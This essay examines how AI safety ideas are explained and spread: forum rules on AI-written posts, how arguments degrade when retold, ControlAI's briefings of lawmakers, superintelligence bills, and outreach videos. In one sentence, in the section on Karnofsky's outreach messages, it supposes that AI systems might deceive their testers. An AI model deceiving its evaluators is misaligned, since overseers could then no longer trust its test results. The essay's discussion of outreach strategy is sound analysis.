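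One reader, who lived in a rural area and had no technical background, found the AI posts so frightening that they had hidden the whole topic and were close to blocking the site. Another, who came almost entirely for the AI posts, asked for better ways to personalise the front page and learned that the site already let users raise or lower any topic. Filters like this work well for readers who want AI posts and readers who don't, but they don't help someone who wants only the good ones. The commenters were also self-selected, and they were reacting to all writing about AI, not just explanations.

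LessWrong also reviews people's first submissions before they appear. This protects readers from crowding, but moderators have to read everything newcomers send.

### When drafts became cheap

In the 2022 discussion of the four strategies, a commenter asked whether exposition was just teaching. The critic answered that a teacher can take questions and notice when a student is confused, whereas an explanation has to work on its own. Teaching is therefore easier, but teaching more people takes more knowledgeable teachers, which the field lacked. The commenter thought an AI might one day teach, once someone could guarantee that it told the truth.

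Language models can now write a competent explanation of most published alignment research within minutes, and answer questions about it for as long as the reader likes. They can make mistakes, as human explainers do. In 2023, the AISafety.info team was working on a prototype chatbot that searched the alignment literature and gave the relevant passages to a language model. Such tools may be more useful than another essay to a reader with a specific question.

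Forums had a different problem, because anyone could now produce a long and fluent post with little effort. In response, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025) banned AI-written text from first-time contributors. Established users could use it if they added substantial value, vouched for everything in it, left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. A 2,000-word explanation would need at least 40 minutes. That is enough to catch careless posting, but Wentworth spent about two hours helping with the single explanation of his mathematics, which he already understood. Someone who has misunderstood a paper can spend 40 minutes explaining it and sincerely vouch for every sentence.

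The moderators had also told people not to write in the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice they used this rule to keep out AI text, and enforced it fairly consistently for new users but not for established ones. A commenter on the policy was confident that many new submissions were AI-generated, but had found them much harder to spot in the previous month or two and expected within months to lose the ability to spot them.

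In early 2026 the moderators changed the rules again. Under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, text that a language model has written or substantially rewritten must go in a marked block that names the model. People may still use AI for research, code and light editing. Software now checks posts by established users as well as new users, and automatically rejects posts that seem to contain too much unmarked AI text.

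The moderators' main reason was that readers want to know what a person thinks. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to hear that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident. What the author thinks matters less in a tutorial on a published method than in an opinion, because readers mainly need the tutorial to be correct. But beginners usually can't check that themselves, so they have to trust that someone else did.

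One moderator had a somewhat different worry, that publishing a text implies it is worth reading, but people who post AI text may not have made that judgement. A commenter added that writing something yourself proves you put work into it, and that AI takes this proof away. In 2022, readers could use effort as a rough sign of quality because a long, clear explanation showed that somebody had cared enough to spend days on it, but fluent writing is now much weaker evidence of that effort.

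Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the new rules lumped together very different ways of using AI. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He had written several popular posts with substantial help from AI, including a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than label them as AI-written. The moderators replied that all four posts he listed were fine, and the site's software hadn't flagged any of them.

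Nanda's case shows that a model can help produce good explanations when an expert supplies the ideas and checks the result. The moderators wouldn't let authors decide whether they had done this, because even respected users had misjudged it too often. Another participant found it strange that they had never noticed a good piece of writing that relied heavily on AI. This may be partly because readers are most likely to notice AI's involvement when the writing is bad.

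The Effective Altruism Forum lets readers decide more for themselves what is worth their time. Its moderators make low-quality posts less visible and require people to disclose their use of AI. They had seen many posts that looked good at first but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. Disclosure helps readers who want to skip AI-assisted posts, but other readers still can't tell from it which of those posts are sound.

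Language models weaken the argument for turning weak researchers into explainers, because they make drafts easy to get. In the example of the strong researcher A and the weaker B, B was useful because correcting B's draft took A less time than writing one. A can now get a draft from a language model with almost no effort. B still helps if B can find mistakes in it that A would otherwise have to fix. If not, A may as well work from the model's draft without B. B can also help in ways other than drafting, such as getting a busy researcher to talk through ideas that nobody has written down, or watching where beginners get lost.

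AI can also do some of the checking, for example by comparing an explanation with the paper it describes. A model may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing, so this probably works best alongside a person who knows the subject. AI can help before publication too. A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy had asked a language model how a certain kind of alignment researcher would respond to a draft post. The draft became much better, but the commenter still hadn't published it. The commenter thought that if the site gave newcomers a standard prompt for this kind of criticism, some would improve their posts and others would decide not to submit them.

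## Outreach to the public and to lawmakers

Someone who has misunderstood an explanation of alignment can still vote, give money to a campaign or write to a member of parliament. Political supporters cause much less crowding than new researchers do, because they don't need mentors and researchers don't have to read what they write. Even Mowshowitz, who argued against growth, made an exception for people who would try to slow AI down. But politicians may act on what their supporters believe, so a mistake that would only waste time in a research project could end up in a law.

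### Whether the cause needs footsoldiers

In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, one user asked why people who thought humanity's survival was at stake were less evangelistic than Christians. The user blamed a prejudice against marketing, and wanted a campaign aimed at all kinds of political and religious groups, in India and China as well as the West. Another user replied that when an idea spreads very easily, the people who hold it become less competent on average. This user argued that the field needed the most capable people, in rooms where nobody lowered the quality of the discussion, rather than "a million footsoldiers who chant the right tribal words without deep understanding".

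The first user thought footsoldiers would be useful anyway. They give part of their income to the cause, vote for politicians who promise to act, and can punish those who break that promise. Telling more people about AI safety also makes it more likely to reach a talented young person who is choosing a career.

The critic answered that several billionaires had already joined, so there was enough money but too few people who could direct it well. Badly informed supporters would also make it easier for opportunists to get grants. The critic thought politicians could do nothing useful yet, and that most of what they might do would make things worse. The critic accepted the point about young talent, but thought it favoured approaching particular groups, such as machine-learning researchers or contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most importantly, the critic expected a community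 full of foot soldiers to make bad collective decisions.

The answer about money looked weaker after FTX collapsed in November 2022, since one of the billionaires was presumably Bankman-Fried. The objection about collective decisions has held up better, but it depends on who makes the decisions. If many newcomers join a forum where readers vote on posts, they change what everyone sees, whereas a campaign group can keep decisions with its staff. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the campaign group ControlAI had more than 200,000 people on its mailing list and between 9 and 15 employees. Its subscribers can email a politician without having a say in strategy, but this also means they can't easily correct the staff's mistakes.

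In a 2019 discussion of a post that called raising awareness of the alignment problem a high-leverage activity, a reader warned that it was also a gamble. People who first meet an argument in a poor version may resist better versions later, which the reader called "idea inoculation". Clumsy campaigning could also make the cause look stupid or low-status, and this might be very hard to undo. The reader was relieved that hardly anyone was trying to raise awareness. Too much status would also be a problem, because it would attract people who wanted to exploit the cause.

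Others explained that the post was about approaching people you already know. The reader, who had been imagining T-shirts and rallies, found this much less dangerous. Someone else still thought that many people doing fairly good outreach might achieve more than a few doing it very well.

The cause doesn't seem to have become a laughing stock. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service were among the signatories of a letter asking for a ban on superintelligence, or AI more capable than humans in all areas. This doesn't show that the 2019 warning was wrong, because nobody has counted the people whom bad advocacy put off. Famous scientists and the heads of AI companies had also warned about AI in the meantime, which may have protected the cause from its clumsier advocates.

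### How an argument changes as people repeat it

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups and events, published a "fidelity model" of spreading ideas in 2017. Fidelity is how closely the idea a listener ends up with matches the one the speaker meant. In the model, it depends on how many ideas a method of communication can cover, how much detail it allows, whether it reaches people in a setting where they are willing to think, and whether the speaker can respond to questions. A long conversation does well on all four, whereas a headline does badly.

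Retelling makes the problem worse. Suppose an argument depends on m conditions, and each person who passes it on keeps each condition with probability p. After k retellings, the chance that the whole argument survives is

p^(k × m)

If each condition in an argument has an 80 percent chance of surviving a retelling, an argument with four conditions has a 41 percent chance of surviving one retelling intact, but only a 7 percent chance of surviving three. An argument with one condition survives three retellings about half the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, because someone who misses the main point will probably lose several conditions at once. Still, the calculation shows why a campaign might prefer to brief politicians directly, and why slogans spread further than careful arguments.

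Outreach can also do harm when people accept only part of the message. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, described this danger in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). To convince a friend that careless AI development is dangerous, you first have to convince them that AI could be very powerful. AI's power is easier to grasp than its danger, so the friend may accept only that part and try to make sure their own country or company builds powerful AI first.

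Karnofsky thought it risky to tell people only that AI will be hugely important, or that it is dangerous, without explaining how. People with a vague idea of the danger might stop worrying as soon as some familiar problem seemed solved. He preferred messages that convey what makes the problem difficult. One was that misaligned AI would threaten everyone, including whoever won a race to build it. Another was that AI systems might deceive their testers, which makes good test results less reassuring. He also favored the message that companies should demonstrate safety before they deploy powerful systems.

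*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) describes a US executive order of September 29 that defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies already covered by "artificial intelligence". Bello objects that the word can then no longer mark the point at which governments would check systems more closely. Anyone who takes the definition literally will also hear a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban all AI. The problem comes from the US government, which chose the definition and has urged its partners to adopt the term, and not from campaigners explaining themselves badly.

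Lawmakers who turn a slogan into a law have to specify what it bans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the definition covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban.

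A British bill introduced the same month uses a narrower test. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. This test is closer to the alignment argument, which is about losing control of AI rather than how intelligent it is.

### Whether warnings helped to start the AI companies

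People who fear that outreach will backfire cite the founding of the leading AI companies more often than any other example. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became an early backer. Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015. Earlier that year, Altman had written to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

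Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman may have been teasing a critic, and other evidence suggests a smaller effect. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build human-level AI when they met Thiel, and might have found another investor. The main technical advances of the 2010s came largely from university and Google researchers who hadn't been inspired by these warnings. Once those advances made AI profitable, somebody would have built large AI companies. The warnings probably affected who founded these companies and when, and perhaps how hard the companies raced, but nobody knows whether the warnings brought powerful AI forward by months or years.

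The warnings may have had benefits too. In September, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* that the heads of some of the biggest AI companies were calling for action on the risks, despite President Trump's strong opposition. Founders who had never heard the warnings might have been less willing to do that, but the risks might also have been smaller.

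Whatever the size of the effect, this is a poor example of the harm that footsoldiers do. Thiel, Musk and Altman were able and powerful people who learned of these ideas through books, conferences and private conversations, the channels that the fidelity model recommends. At least some of them understood the danger but drew a different conclusion about what to do. The case therefore counts more against persuading a few rich founders than against informing voters, who can't start an AI company. Voters could still contribute to an AI race by supporting a government that wants to win one.

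Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky as thinking that the odds of the whole field doing good rather than harm are worse than 51 to 49, though he is still excited to work on AI safety.

### What briefing lawmakers has achieved

ControlAI tries to tell as many lawmakers as possible that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks each to support its campaign publicly. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, reported in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (February 2026) that the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had backed the campaign.

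By May, 125 lawmakers (93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures) had signed a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They did not call for a ban in the statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group first wanted to raise awareness, and moved towards calling for a ban as lawmakers came to understand the problem.

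About 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign, according to lgonza. That rate may not hold for politicians in general, because those who accept a meeting with a group they have never heard of are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the email.

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. They disclosed that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their comparison counts different kinds of politicians together. The table uses their figures but counts only members of the House of Commons, who made up about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters in Westminster.

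| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on parliament | What MPs supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | A referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | A motion calling for a climate law |

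ControlAI's result looks respectable but not exceptional. By this measure it was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two campaigns, but it began with no contacts in parliament and a subject that few politicians knew anything about, while the others took up causes that already had wide support.

The Big Ask, a campaign run by Friends of the Earth, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. By the time the Act passed, 64 percent of MPs had signed the campaign's motion and around 200,000 people had written to their MPs. In May 2026, ControlAI had the support of about 7 percent of MPs.

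ControlAI's volunteers provide some evidence of what members of the public can achieve by writing to lawmakers. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States. British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by the time of lgonza's assessment, which estimated that these alone won 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took three minutes, winning one supporter required 50 to 100 hours of volunteers' time. ControlAI's three advisers worked for 16 months to get 125 supporters, or about 60 hours per supporter. The emails were therefore not much less efficient per hour than the advisers' work, and they used time that most of the senders would never have spent on AI safety.

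Samuel Buteau, who posts as Ishual, did most of the work in Canada. He had been a senior safety scientist on the research team of Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reported more than 200 briefings since July 2025, to over 135 of Canada's roughly 430 lawmakers, and said that more than 40 parliamentarians publicly supported the group's Canadian statement. These results don't show what an untrained campaigner would achieve, and the work took time that Buteau would otherwise have spent on research. Alfour also testified about superintelligence to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada.

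A think-tank director who briefs European officials counted about 40 members of the US Congress (7 percent) who had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Both parties were well represented. The director gave a doubling time of about 5.5 months, but that rate can't describe the whole period, because growth from five members to 40 would mean doubling only about every 13 months. The count includes members who have merely raised the subject. The director estimated that only about three had engaged with it much more deeply.

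Outreach in Britain has put proposals before parliament. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment drafted with the group's input. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced the bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. The government declined to support it, and Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The American bill is also unlikely to pass, and Cappelletti wrote that Congress had done little to restrain the industry. So far ControlAI can show that it has influenced what politicians say and propose, but not that it has changed policy.

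Even the effect of outreach on debate is hard to separate from the effect of events. The think-tank director thought that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed officials because of the threat it might pose to computer security, had perhaps done more for political awareness than all the campaign groups combined. Yet officials who heard about Mythos often worried only about cyberattacks. The director believed that people need to know the argument beforehand to see why such an event matters. If so, campaigning and events make each other more effective, and measuring their effects separately will miss part of what each contributes.

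Lawmakers also hear from companies. British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These numbers suggest that 125 signatures are a small part of what ministers consider. They don't measure influence, though, since ministers often have good reasons to meet companies and ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers.

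### Videos and public opinion

Videos reach far more people than briefings do, but their effects are harder to judge. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) compared channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched. They then adjusted for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and how well the message matched what they thought people should hear, and divided the result by cost. Austin disclosed that Manifund, their funding organisation, had paid for such videos and might pay for more.

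A reader estimated that a 27-minute film with 507,000 views drew an unadjusted 228 minutes of viewing per dollar. The reader guessed that people watched a third of the film on average, or about 4.6 million minutes in total, and that the $20,000 prize it won covered its costs. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an advertisement for a training programme, gives a typical figure of about 120 minutes per dollar, or 50 cents for an hour of attention.

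The value of that hour is much less certain. One organisation that makes such videos estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At 50 cents per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between $1.50 and $150. Another reader complained that the study measured how much people watched rather than what changed as a result. The study may help a funder find the cheaper of two similar videos, but it can't show that either affected policy or even changed viewers' minds.

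Outreach groups can reach more people by working with creators who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Hundreds of newcomers starting channels would probably reach far fewer people than a handful of partnerships like these, though some might eventually build an audience.

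Experiments provide some evidence that warnings about AI change opinions, at least briefly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe. They did not make readers less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which is a common fear about such campaigns. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading, which is very different from how they vote.

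Research on other political subjects suggests that lasting change is difficult. In deep canvassing, campaigners have long, non-judgemental conversations with people at their doors. Experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that this shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would raise support from 50 to about 53 percent if the public were evenly divided and opinions followed a bell curve. Ordinary campaign contact has almost no effect on how people vote in general elections. People may have weaker opinions about AI than about the subjects of those experiments, which would make them easier to persuade but also easier for the other side to win back.

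Polls don't measure the effect of outreach either. The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. ChatGPT appeared between the two polls, and people had many reasons to worry about it besides extinction. The think-tank director observed that people express concern about AI when a pollster asks about it, but seldom mention it when asked what matters most to them. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect anyone's vote. Wilson also complained on the EA Forum that existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media coverage after a wave of attention following ChatGPT's release.

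### Whether caution held outreach back

Alfour thinks that the AI safety community wasted years because it feared that speaking plainly would do harm. Before ControlAI began its briefings, he says, policy experts told him that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction or superintelligence. Some warned of "downside risks" and advised him to campaign on current problems instead. Alfour believes the 112 supporters proved them wrong.

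He describes political work as four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. Most policy groups treat persuasion as the obstacle, so they worry about seeming respectable. In his experience it is the easiest step, because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive once they hear of the danger. He blames a pattern he calls "the Spectre", in which the community keeps finding defensible things to do instead of telling people about extinction risk, such as technical research or campaigns about something else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the field deliberately excluded the public, for strategic reasons that seemed good at the time.

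The think-tank director's account gives some evidence for the habit that Alfour describes. The director recalled that about ten organisations, most of which had previously called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. The director hesitated for two weeks before declining to sign, but thought the others had made a defensible choice.

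A critic in the comments on Alfour's post doubted that the signatures meant much. Only 35 of the 112 signatories were MPs, out of 650 in total, and 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had said anything about superintelligence. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. This commenter thought information might be enough to get lawmakers to take fake actions, but that they would take real ones only if they accepted the worldview behind them. Alfour replied that he was trying to build a series of increasingly difficult public actions. The bill and the letter that followed in September go further than the original statement, which supports him, though neither has yet cost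 a company any money.

The experts seem to have made two predictions, and the signatures test only one of them. If they said that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction, they were wrong. But outreach could also do harm if politicians listen and then pass a bad law, or if one party adopts AI safety as its cause and the other opposes it. Those harms would appear later, and a campaign could collect many signatures before then. Leicht's warning about a popular movement concerns this kind of harm, so ControlAI's early success is weak evidence against it.

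Avoiding public outreach also has risks. In a discussion under *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, one commenter replied to two scenarios in which public advocacy goes wrong. The commenter said it is just as easy to imagine researchers making steady technical progress but failing for lack of public support. Which scenario seems more likely depends partly on how much time is left and on whether governments would act sensibly if they understood the danger.

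Alfour also argues that it is dishonest for people who believe in extinction risk to work on AI policy without making that belief clear, whatever results they get. ControlAI itself had earlier run a campaign about deepfakes, which one commenter called misleading and suspected was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. Even if he is right, a group that campaigns on present harms while mainly worrying about extinction invites that suspicion, and lawmakers who share it may not believe the group's next warning.
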